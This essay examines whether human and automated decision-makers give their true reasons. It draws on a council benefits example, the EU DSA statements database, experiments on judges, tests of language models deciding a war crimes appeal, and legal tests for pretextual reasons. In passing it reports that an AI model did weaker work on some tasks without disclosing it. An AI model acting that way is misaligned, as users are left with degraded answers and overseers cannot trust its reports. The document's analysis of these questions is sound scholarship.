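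The wheelchair may help her more than any of this, because it reveals something about her health, and UK law restricts fully automated decisions that use health data. To make such a decision, the council would need either her explicit consent or both a basis in law or contract and a substantial public interest. Otherwise, it has to involve an officer meaningfully in the decision. The officer could decide whether a quote commits money, which the system has no rule for.

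As a public body, the council must also act fairly under ordinary administrative law. English courts often require officials to give reasons on that basis, and those reasons must address the main points in dispute, which is more than the data protection rules demand.

### Reasons by the billion

On paper, the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the kind of reasons a judge gives. An online service that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts relied on, any use of automation, the law or contract term applied, why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. Online platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026.

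In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared these with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's data the most inconsistent. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gave platforms a lot of discretion over how much they disclosed.

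A much smaller study, Brandes's *Record Sufficiency* (2026), examined the content of one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for that explanation. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. Twenty-four of the 25 failed a stricter standard, which accepted only a statement of fact about the particular item. The one that passed concerned a browser extension that a platform had removed for requesting two named permissions it didn't use.

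One platform filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another explained that it had entered the date of its decision as the date of the content because the deciding team didn't know the real date and the form wouldn't upload without one. As Brandes points out, platforms can fill in a required field without giving the relevant information.

The sample is tiny, a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it, and users may receive fuller statements than the public database shows. For example, the database has no field for redress, which the user's copy must explain. Still, the results suggest what a council should expect if it requires software to fill in a "reasons" field four hundred times a minute.

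### What a decision record should keep

Brandes proposes a remedy that begins before anyone writes to the affected person. Organisations tend to keep the evidence and the outcome but lose the step between them. A decision record should preserve that step so that a later reader can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The proposal consists of ten questions, which an officer could answer for Ms Osei like this:

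| Question | Entry for Ms Osei |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim? | Ms Osei: £1,000 of her savings is committed to a wheelchair repair |
| Why was the claim unsettled? | The policy doesn't cover quotes |
| What material did the decider consider? | Bank statement and repairer's quote |
| Who or what decided? | An officer, after the system referred the question |
| Under which rule, and how? | Money is committed if a document obliges the applicant to pay; the quote does not |
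| What was the result, and how long does it hold? | Refusal of this application; 28 days to send new evidence |
| What does the result not establish? | That the repair is unnecessary or that she was dishonest |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | She has no invoice or signed order |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The arithmetic, yes; the officer's reading of "committed" was a judgment |
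| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | Review by another officer, on that reading or on the evidence |

The database's form has room for full answers to four of these questions and partial answers to two. It has no place to say why the matter was unsettled, what the result depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. In the 25 statements, the platforms' free text touched on any of those four points only twice.

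The ten questions don't cover earlier decisions, so the council would have to add the factors and precedents it relied on. The record would supply almost everything else in the better letter to Ms Osei, so the letter-writing model would not have to guess.

A complete record can still be wrong, and readers can detect only some errors from the record alone. Brandes wrote a sample record of a decision in which a system had misapplied its rule about changes to clinical trials. The record passed every automatic check, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would find the mistake. Brandes then falsified the record of another decision, turning a split vote into a unanimous one. That record also passed every check, and a reader could detect the lie only by comparing the record with something the decider did not write, such as the voting platform's log.

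If the record in Ms Osei's case listed an invoice and the council had refused her for lack of one, a reviewer would notice at once. A reviewer would not spot a false reason this way, so the record should come with system logs that neither the officer nor the drafting model can edit.

### When a chat assistant refuses

Chat assistants also refuse requests for dangerous information or for help with topics that a business has placed off limits. These refusals rarely have the legal or similarly serious effects that trigger the data protection rules, so the main standards for explaining them are the ones AI companies write for their own models.

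Under Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 on how its Claude models should behave, Claude should be open about declining a request but doesn't always have to explain why. It should not deliberately do weaker work and present it as its best. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't tell them why, so that they can look elsewhere.

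OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, had a similar rule in its 2025 versions. The assistant should usually tell the user when it is declining to follow an instruction, but it may not make sense to explain exactly why, for instance if someone else gave the instruction. Both companies therefore treat disclosing a refusal as a firmer duty than explaining it, much as courts announce a result without full reasons when they decide by summary order.

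The firmer duty should come first because a user who gets a quietly weakened answer doesn't know that anything is missing, while a user who gets an unexplained refusal can rephrase the request or try another service. If Ms Osei asked an assistant to draft her request for a review, and it left out her best argument without telling her, she would probably send the draft. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

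Users seem to want more than a bare refusal. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester et al., 2024) compared several styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something the assistant could do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Answers that gave general information but left out actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive for asking made little difference.

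These studies measured how people felt about a refusal, but a pleasant refusal can still mislead. A partial answer is honest only if the assistant says what it left out, which could make the answer somewhat less popular. Saying "I can't" can also easily mislead, because it may mean that the assistant lacks the ability or that a rule forbids it. Someone who hears that an assistant can't open a file will convert the file and try again, which wastes their time if the real obstacle is a policy about the file's contents.

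### When reasons can stay private

Some true reasons would cause harm if deployers disclosed them. In the UK, a bank that has reported a customer on suspicion of money laundering may commit an offence if it tells the customer about the report. An assistant that explained exactly which detail of a chemistry question made it refuse would help the next person rephrase the question. The DSA exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from its duty to give reasons because spammers would use the reasons to improve their spam.

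Deployers often extend this worry about gaming to everything they do. Whether it is justified depends on what people can do with the information. If the council reveals that it accepts invoices, applicants will get invoices and so commit the money, as the rule intends. But if its fraud check flags invoices with a particular formatting error, forgers who learned this would correct the error and go on forging. The council therefore has good grounds to keep the fraud check secret, but no good grounds to hide the rule on invoices. A scoring model that relies on the length of the form would also be easy to game, but that is a reason to stop using length.

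Other people's privacy is a narrower ground for withholding information. It can justify withholding Mr Hale's file from Ms Osei, or other customers' scores from CK, but it seldom prevents people from being told how a deployer used their own data.

Courts have faced a harder version of this problem in national security cases. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects partly on the basis of secret evidence. The judges accepted that the government could withhold its sources and much of the detail, but it had to tell each suspect enough about the allegations for him to instruct his lawyers effectively, even if that meant revealing something it wanted to keep secret. Giving him only general assertions was not enough when the secret evidence was decisive.

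A refused grant is far less serious than a control order, but the secrets involved are usually smaller too. If the council suspected a forged invoice, its letter could read:

> We have refused your application because we could not confirm that the invoice you sent is genuine. We do not disclose how we check invoices, because that would help people forge them. Your repairer can confirm the invoice by calling the number below. You can also ask for a review by an officer who will see our full reasons.

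The council tells her what the issue is, that it is withholding something, its ground for withholding it, and two ways she can respond. It puts the full reason in the decision record, where the reviewing officer can test both the suspicion and the need for secrecy. The council must not substitute a safer reason that played no part in the decision. If it cited her savings, she would spend the 28 days arguing about the £2,000 limit instead of answering the doubt about her invoice.

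## Whether judges' reasons match what moved them

A duty to give the real reasons for a decision is useful only if the decision-maker can supply them. Judges should be good at this, since giving reasons is part of their job. Over the past decade, researchers have tested this by giving many judges the same case with a few details varied at random, then comparing their rulings with the reasons they gave.

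### The likeable defendant

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes by supplying an army that committed them. The only issue was whether a conviction required that he had "specifically directed" his help at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this, which favoured acquittal, and the others received one that did not.

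The researchers also invented two defendants. Ante Horvat was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's character was relevant to the legal issue. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

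The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. When the precedent supported the conviction, every judge upheld Vuković's and only about 40% upheld Horvat's, according to figures in *Judge AI*. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, the statute and sometimes policy, but none mentioned the defendant's character.

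The researchers assigned the defendants at random, so a gap this large suggests that a good number of judges would have ruled differently on the other man, though nobody could identify those judges by reading their reasons. The results don't show that any particular judge gave false reasons, because some of those who upheld Vuković's conviction would have upheld Horvat's too.

The same thing could easily happen at the council. An officer might accept a quote that came with a courteous note, reject an identical one that came with a page of abuse, and give respectable reasons in both letters.

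The experiment was small, with 32 judges according to Spamann and Klöhn's working paper and 31 according to their later paper, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). *Judge AI*, which reanalyses the data on 31, estimates the effect of the defendant at 35 points. The judges also worked quickly in an unfamiliar area of law and wrote only 93 words on average. Three voted to reverse the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, which looks more like haste than concealment.

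The judges were not necessarily defying the law either, because both precedents were weak. The helpful passage in one was a dictum, and a judge could distinguish the other because it concerned an officer in the same organisation as the people who committed the crimes. *Judge AI* also points out that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended, although a judge who did so should have mentioned it.

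Larger experiments have had mixed results. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them and at best weak evidence that the law did. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave the war crimes appeal to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. This version included a stronger precedent for acquittal. The judges were also asked for a prison sentence after each saw a short, medium or long one as an anchor, a figure that tends to pull later estimates towards it. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of the anchor and the defendant's traits.

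So the evidence that precedent had little influence in these experiments is stronger than the evidence that sympathy had a lot. Whether or not sympathy had much influence, a judge's citation of a precedent is poor evidence that the precedent determined the result.

### Influences that judges leave out

Judges can also leave a proper influence out of their stated reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases", and in surveys most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays little part in their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the war crimes appeal to 48 judges in Zhejiang province. Each judge received either one of the two weak precedents or a strong one for acquittal. The strong precedent was the tribunal's ruling in the general's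 own appeal, with the names and some facts changed.

The judges upheld 86% and 82% of the convictions with the weak precedents, and 40% with the strong one. They spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, and most opened the precedent first. But only 14 of the 48 mentioned it in their reasons, six of them to say they would not follow it. When Liu and colleagues removed those 14 judges from the data, the strong precedent's effect was about the same. Only ten judges received the strong precedent, so the size of its effect is uncertain, but the result would be unlikely if the precedent made no difference.

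Liu and colleagues call this the exact opposite of the American result, in which judges generally cited the precedent, and often claimed to follow it, without any sign that it had influenced their rulings. The rulings differed partly because the American judges were given only the two weak precedents, which made little difference to the Chinese judges either. The difference in the reasons is more informative. American judges are expected to cite cases and Chinese judges are expected not to, and both groups largely wrote what their profession expects.

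Leaving out a proper influence still harms the person who loses, who can't distinguish a precedent that nobody mentions.

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges to see how they justify rulings influenced by an irrelevant factor. The judges were strategic in interpreting legal standards and concepts and in deciding whether a law applied. They also found or denied that one event caused another or that an event was foreseeable, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

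An officer who disliked Ms Osei could do most of this with the council's short rule. The officer could read "committed" strictly, doubt that the repair is "essential", or infer from the date of the quote that she never meant to book the work. Liu and Li conclude that detailed reasons do not guarantee transparency.

### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

Reasons could still be valuable if writing them led to better decisions, as Kitto believed. Zhuang Liu tested this in one of four experiments, involving 184 Chinese judges in all, for the doctoral dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). The judges considered a case in which a poor man, taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle after her waters broke, hit someone who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay the victim's lost income in full, which was more than he could easily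 afford. Some judges wrote their reasons before deciding whether to reduce the sum, and others decided first. Those who wrote first were more inclined to follow the law.

In another experiment, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions and reasons, with the judges' names removed. This made no detectable difference. But anonymous classroom discussion is weak scrutiny, and judges might respond more to an appeal court that can reverse them.

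In Liu's later paper, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), judges saw material designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material affected them significantly less if they had to write their reasons before deciding. A compulsory pause for thought had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing reasons. When judges delegated the writing, as many American judges do to their clerks, their bias increased.

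The last result is relevant to a council where officers make the decisions and a language model drafts the letters. Having to write "a quote does not oblige you to pay" might make an officer wonder whether that is fair to someone with a broken wheelchair. If the officer only has to press "refuse" and the model supplies a fluent paragraph, the officer has less reason to stop and wonder, and may find the paragraph reassuring. Liu studied judges, not benefits officers with drafting software, but the situations are similar enough to justify testing this arrangement before a council adopts it. As a simple precaution, the officer could write the deciding reason in a sentence before the model drafts anything.

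Following the law more closely is not always an improvement. The disabled tenant whose repairer sends invoices only after payment would do better with an officer willing to bend the rule. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four experiments to test whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from a legal rule when it conflicts with what seems fair. Their later work with language models, described below, indicates that a demand for reasons affects human decisions in such cases.

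Outside the laboratory, Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, studied a rule that required US federal contracting officials to give reasons for awarding certain contracts above a set value without competition. Officials subject to the rule became substantially more likely to hold a competition, which was the statute's aim. The rule also seems to have reduced the number of contracts awarded. Some sophisticated parties kept their contracts just under the threshold, which suggests that they didn't see the requirement as an empty formality.

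The officials had to give reasons for only one of their options, so that option took more work to choose. A council that requires written reasons for refusals but not for grants should expect its officers to grant somewhat more often, an effect it may welcome.

### The same appeal before language models

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent 25 times and asked for a ruling with a paragraph of reasons. The table compares the 100 runs with the American judges and with 91 law students who had decided the same appeal for Spamann and Klöhn.

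| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent affected rulings | Not detectably | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant's character affected rulings | Yes | Not detectably | Not detectably |
| Reasons that mention precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Reasons that mention the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Reasons that mention policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Reasons that mention sympathy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

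GPT-4o cited precedent, and precedent did affect its rulings, so its stated reasons appear more honest than the judges'. But it cited precedent far more often than precedent changed the result. It upheld 49 of 50 convictions when the precedent supported them and still upheld about three-quarters when the precedent went against them. Posner and Saran suggest that a bias towards upholding the lower court's decision may explain much of this.

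Some of their other instructions separated the model's reasons from its rulings more clearly. When they told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it discussed the defendant's regret and dismissed it. The precedent no longer had a significant effect on the rulings, yet the model still cited it in 89% of its reasons. They also gave it the case with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction, and told it to decide according to each of five legal philosophies in turn. It upheld the conviction every time, though as a "legal realist" it justified the ruling by the realities of modern warfare instead of the legal doctrine it had relied on before.

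In one test, Posner and Saran asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The defendant's character, though irrelevant, then had a significant effect on its answers. Posner and Saran describe this effect as similar to the one on the judges, but they also report that the model agreed more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which would be the reverse of what the judges did. Whichever direction the effect took, the model's reasons, like the judges', never mentioned the defendant's character.

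The method may partly explain why GPT-4o seemed unaffected by sympathy in the main experiment. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it to process, so it worked from summaries. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with 14 other combinations of models and settings, eight of which could take the full documents. The defendant's character had an effect in four of those eight, though in one of the four the effect favoured the unsympathetic defendant. Twelve of the 14 still ruled more like the students than like the judges.

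Posner has since reported another experiment, with GPT-5, on choice of law, the question of which place's law governs a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of his April 2026 lecture, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the AI applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner still doubts that AI systems make their decisions for the reasons they give.

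Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found similar rigidity across about 50,000 decisions. They compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Having to give reasons changed the human participants' answers but hardly changed the models'. If newer models behave the same way, a deployer can't assume that making a model justify its decisions will improve them.

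### Irrelevant facts that do sway models

In other experiments, models did not simply apply the law. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or education, the judge's age, or whether the court had broadcast the trial. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions, leaving out cases in which the altered detail could be legally relevant. The models' sentencing was pervasively inconsistent and biased, especially in response to demographic details. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer.

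Differences in study design probably explain part of the disagreement. The war crimes appeal had two possible outcomes and a single legal issue, so a small bias would seldom reverse the ruling, but the same bias could change a prison sentence by a month. Hu and colleagues also had many more cases than Posner and Saran had runs, so they could detect much smaller effects. A grant decision, like the appeal, has two possible outcomes, but Ms Osei's case depends on a word whose meaning is unsettled, so even a slight bias could decide it.

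In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own. A personal statement from the defendant, often an emotional one, left most verdicts unchanged, but it made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. Each juror had an assigned background and political outlook, so these results are weak evidence about a model instructed to be neutral.

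In Wu's method, each simulated juror gave brief reasons for its verdict, and the model then checked whether the verdict was consistent with them. If it wasn't, the model produced a new verdict. The verdicts that passed this check still varied with the defendant's background.

### Whether judges owe their true reasons

Long before the experiments, legal scholars were arguing about whether judges who leave out what moved them are doing anything wrong. David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) argues for a strong duty of honesty, because statutes and precedents can't restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about them and write another. But this duty covers only what judges are aware of, so a judge who sincerely thought that the lack of "specific direction" decided Horvat's appeal has not broken it, even if Horvat's remorse made the difference.

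Scott Idleman's *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995) treats candour as a value that a judge may have to weigh against others, such as public confidence in the courts, which might weaken if an opinion dwelt on the judge's doubts. This argument is risky for a deployer to use, because a deployer such as the council would decide for itself when the truth is imprudent, and the truth will often seem imprudent when it would help someone appeal.

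Micah Schwartzman takes a middle position in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008). He argues that judges must be sincere, meaning they must believe that the reasons they publish justify the decision, but they need not be candid about everything else that was on their minds. A judge who disliked Vuković and also found the prosecution's legal argument sound could meet this standard. A council that honestly believes quotes are not enough could also meet it, even if its scoring model refused Ms Osei because of her postcode, so sincerity alone would not protect her.

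The experiments don't show whether judges hide their sympathies or fail to notice them. Liu and Li write of factors that judges know they should not consider, which suggests concealment. But a short pause helped in Liu's experiments, which fits better with an influence that judges can partly correct once they stop to think. If judges are mostly unaware of the influence, urging them to be candid will achieve little. The same applies to instructing a language model to report its real reasons, because it may have no reliable access to them.

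### What to ask of an AI system

One response is to expect less from AI systems. If federal judges can't be relied on to disclose what moved them, it seems odd to demand that a council's software do so. Courts don't always give reasons, either. *The Blank Sheet* (Engel, 2025) reports that the German Constitutional Court gives no written reasons for more than 90% of its rulings. The standard of faithfulness that judges meet is lower than the tone of their judgments suggests, so a deployer that promises "the same transparency as a judge" isn't promising much.

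But having to give reasons also exposes judges' decisions to review and constrains what they decide, as suggested by their saying "it won't write" about a decision they can't justify in a written opinion. Stiglitz's study of contracting officials and Liu's study of judges provide evidence of this constraint, though neither shows that giving reasons removes bias.

The constraint that giving reasons places on judges carries over poorly to AI systems. A scoring model's output is final before anyone drafts the letter explaining it, and the models that Katz and Zamir tested hardly changed their answers when they had to give reasons. The deployer therefore has to impose the constraint. Even requiring every letter to cite the policy would stop few decisions, because a language model can find a respectable reason for almost any decision.

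Review carries over to AI systems much better, and there is a good argument for holding them to a higher standard than judges. A judge can't forget Vuković and decide the same appeal again with Horvat as the defendant, so Spamann and Klöhn had to compare different judges, and they learned about the group rather than any one judge. The council can rerun Ms Osei's application with another postcode or a politer covering note as often as it likes. It also has more reason to check, because a model's bias can affect everyone who applies, whereas judges' sympathies differ and an applicant may get a different officer next time.

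The council would need many runs to detect a small effect. A test with a hundred runs, like the one in *Judge AI*, should detect an effect as large as the paper's estimate for human judges. It would probably miss an effect of five percentage points, which could still change the result for hundreds of people over ten thousand applications.

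## How courts detect false or late reasons

Legal Action Group's *Adequacy of reasons*, a guide to English tribunal practice, states that a tribunal must give the reasons that led to its decision, not a later rationalisation, but concedes that nobody may be able to tell the difference. Courts can't rerun an official's decision to check, so they rely on warning signs. A reason is suspect if it arrives late, if it didn't count against someone else in a similar case, if it doesn't fit the records, or if it keeps changing. An auditor can look for the same signs in an AI system.

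### Reasons that arrive late

In the leading American case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, because it thought courts had already established that managers must not trade at such a time. The Supreme Court found that courts had not established this. Justice Frankfurter's opinion held that a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds on which the agency acted, so the Court would not supply better grounds that the SEC may have had.

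The SEC reconsidered, relied this time on the statute and its own experience of reorganisations, and reached the same result. The Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. A person who wins on this point therefore gets a new decision, which may be another refusal.

In England, Andrei Ermakov applied to Westminster council for housing after moving from Greece. In January 1994 the council sent a letter refusing, saying he had made himself homeless because he could have stayed in accommodation in Greece. He went to court, and in June a council officer swore a statement giving fundamentally different reasons. By then the council admitted that the reason in its letter was inaccurate. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal ruled that he was entitled to have the decision quashed. Later evidence may correct a slip or clear up vague wording, but Lord Justice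 Hutchison wrote that its function should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

In the *Inclusion Housing* judgment (2020), a High Court judge explained that courts are suspicious of late reasons because people naturally try to bolster a decision once someone challenges it. That worry doesn't apply to logs and meeting notes made before the decision, so a court may use them if they are consistent with the stated reasons.

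Sometimes it is too late to give reasons. In May 2024, a benefits tribunal rejected a man's claim over an industrial injury. He said he had promptly asked for written reasons, but the tribunal service had no record of the request, and a judge refused to accept a late request. The recording of the hearing was blank. In *MN v SSWP (II)* (2026), the Upper Tribunal held that it was no longer practicable to write the reasons, set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing. The benefits department agreed, because a statement written so late would not accurately show what evidence the first tribunal had considered.

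A language model can write a fluent statement of reasons for a two-year-old refusal in seconds, even with no evidence of why the application was refused. So if Ms Osei asks for more detail and the council no longer has the decision record and logs, the council should decide her application again.

The ban on late reasons comes from the law on officials. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that an American appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if that court gave the wrong reasons. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that a flat ban goes too far for officials as well, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible. If the council learned after refusing Ms Osei that her arrears were only £300, it would be silly to ignore this. But the council can make a new decision on that ground and let her answer it, which takes little more effort than rewriting the old letter.

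This check is weaker for AI than it looks. Courts worry about reasons that appear after a challenge, often months later. But if a language model composed its reasons a second after the refusal, they would reach Ms Osei the same day, and a court would probably treat them as given on time. So an auditor needs to know the order of events inside the system as well as the date on the letter.

### Someone who was treated better

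Lawyers in American criminal trials can reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. But since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor who seems to be rejecting people because of race must offer a neutral reason, and the judge then decides whether it is genuine. Almost any neutral reason is enough to reach that last step, even an implausible one, so the outcome depends on how the judge tests it.

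*Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) shows how courts can detect a false reason by comparing the people it was applied to with those it wasn't. Texas prosecutors in a death penalty case had rejected 10 of the 11 eligible black jury candidates. One of them, Billy Jean Fields, firmly supported the death penalty. The prosecutor claimed that Fields would vote for death only if a murderer could not be rehabilitated, which misdescribed his testimony. Sandra Hearn, who was white, had said something like that, and the prosecution accepted her without further questions on the subject. The Supreme Court held that it is evidence of discrimination if the reason for rejecting a black candidate applies just as well to a similar candidate of another race who is allowed to serve. It found such comparisons more powerful than the statistics alone.

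Lawyers call someone like Hearn a comparator. The court also looked at how prosecutors had treated candidates before choosing among them. Before asking candidates for their views on the death penalty, prosecutors described an execution in graphic detail to 53% of the black candidates but only 6% of the white ones.

A similar pattern appeared in the case of Curtis Flowers, whom the same Mississippi prosecutor tried six times for a quadruple murder. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Death Row Conviction Is Struck Down* (2019), the prosecutor rejected 41 of 42 black candidates across those trials. Justia's summary of *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) reports that, at the sixth trial, the prosecution asked five black candidates 145 questions and the eleven white jurors 12, an average of 29 each compared with about one. Someone who answers 29 questions is much more likely to supply a usable reason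 for rejection than someone who answers one. The prosecution rejected Carolyn Wright partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. Several white candidates also had ties to people in the case, but the prosecution never asked about those ties.

A reviewer could check Ms Osei's letter by looking for applicants who had only a quote and were paid. The relevant applicants are those whose savings fell below £2,000 only when the council left out the quoted cost. Someone with £1,500 and a quote would not be a useful comparison because she would have qualified anyway.

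Suppose the reviewer finds 50 such applicants, of whom the system paid ten. The reason in Ms Osei's letter did not prevent payment in those ten cases. The system may have varied by chance from run to run, or followed an unwritten exception. If nine of the ten lived in one prosperous postcode and few of the others did, the reviewer should suspect something worse. The reviewer should also check whether the system asked some applicants for an invoice before deciding but refused others without asking.

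### A reason that doesn't fit the record

In March 2018, the US Secretary of Commerce decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found his choice reasonable on the evidence but sent the decision back because it didn't believe the reason he gave.

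The court had an unusually full record, including more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The Secretary had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". Officials approached two other parts of the government before the Secretary himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the Department of Justice's letter requesting the question, and the Department of Justice declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

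The court rejected a respectable justification because it wasn't the real reason for the decision. This counts against the view, which Babic and Cohen attribute to Hadfield, that a decision-maker may cite any legitimate reason that fits the data. But the ruling is narrow, since officials may still have political or other unstated motives as long as the reason they state is also real. Justice Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely for pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. He feared that opponents of any policy would now demand a search of the agency's files.

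An auditor would compare Ms Osei's letter with the system's logs. If the scoring model never received her quote, or produced its score before another program had read the attachment, the quote can't explain the refusal. A log showing that the system did receive the quote proves much less, because the system may have ignored it. The auditor would also check the instructions given to the model that drafted the letter. An instruction such as "Write a reason for this refusal that is consistent with our policy" would give the model nearly the same task as the policy director's.

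### Reasons that keep changing

The standard American method for testing an employer's reasons comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at an aircraft company and joined a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics, he applied, and it turned him down because of the protest. The Supreme Court set out three steps:

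1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, was qualified and was rejected, and that the employer went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext, for instance because the company kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparable.

In later cases, the court held that jurors who disbelieve the employer's reason may infer discrimination but don't have to. An employer might lie to hide something embarrassing but lawful.

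Courts often treat a change of story as a sign of pretext. In *Miller-El*, after the defence pointed out that the prosecutor had misdescribed Fields's views, the prosecutor instead brought up the criminal conviction of Fields's brother. The Supreme Court said this "reeks of afterthought". Texas also defended its use of the graphic description with an argument that had first appeared in a judge's dissent. The court found that the argument failed to account for four of the eight black candidates who had heard the description.

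Suppose Ms Osei's letter cites the quote, the reply to her complaint cites her total savings, and the council's chatbot tells her she filled in the form wrongly. If one officer had given all three answers, she would reasonably suspect a cover-up. A language model may give different answers because its output is partly random or because she phrased the question differently. The changes are therefore weaker evidence of a cover-up, but they are good evidence that at least some of the answers don't report what decided her case.

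Consistency is also easy to fake, because a model that can see the first letter will probably repeat the reason given there. A better check is to have it explain the decision several times from the original file, without the letter, and see whether the main reason stays the same.

The three steps also suggest who should have to prove what. Ms Osei could show that she would qualify if her quote counted, and perhaps that someone similar was paid. The council should then have to produce the decision record, because it holds nearly all the evidence and anyone can state a legitimate reason. British discrimination law already goes further than the American test, because the organisation has to prove that it did not discriminate once the facts could support a finding that it did.

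### Why courts seldom question the decision-maker

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he set the rates that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. They had questioned him at length, including about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. Nobody may question a judge in that way, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect.

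American courts make an exception when there is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The census case met that standard, but even there the Secretary never had to testify. Testimony might not reveal the real reason anyway. In *Miller-El*, Justice Breyer observed that even the prosecutor may not know the real basis for rejecting a juror.

English courts rarely hear oral evidence when they review official decisions. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) calls the result "a sort of deal", in which challengers seldom get to question officials but can hold them to their formal records. Cornwall Council, for example, approved 25 houses, stating that this complied with a policy allowing about 12. It later told a court that its planning committee had known all along that the scheme broke the policy. The Court of Appeal held that the council should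 not have been allowed to contradict its own records. The objectors still gained nothing, because the council had by then approved the houses again with correct reasons.

The reasons for shielding judges and officials mostly don't apply to AI systems. A model holds no office whose independence needs protection, and inspecting it doesn't take a minister away from work. Officers who work with the system still have some claim to be shielded, and a supplier may plead trade secrecy, as in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

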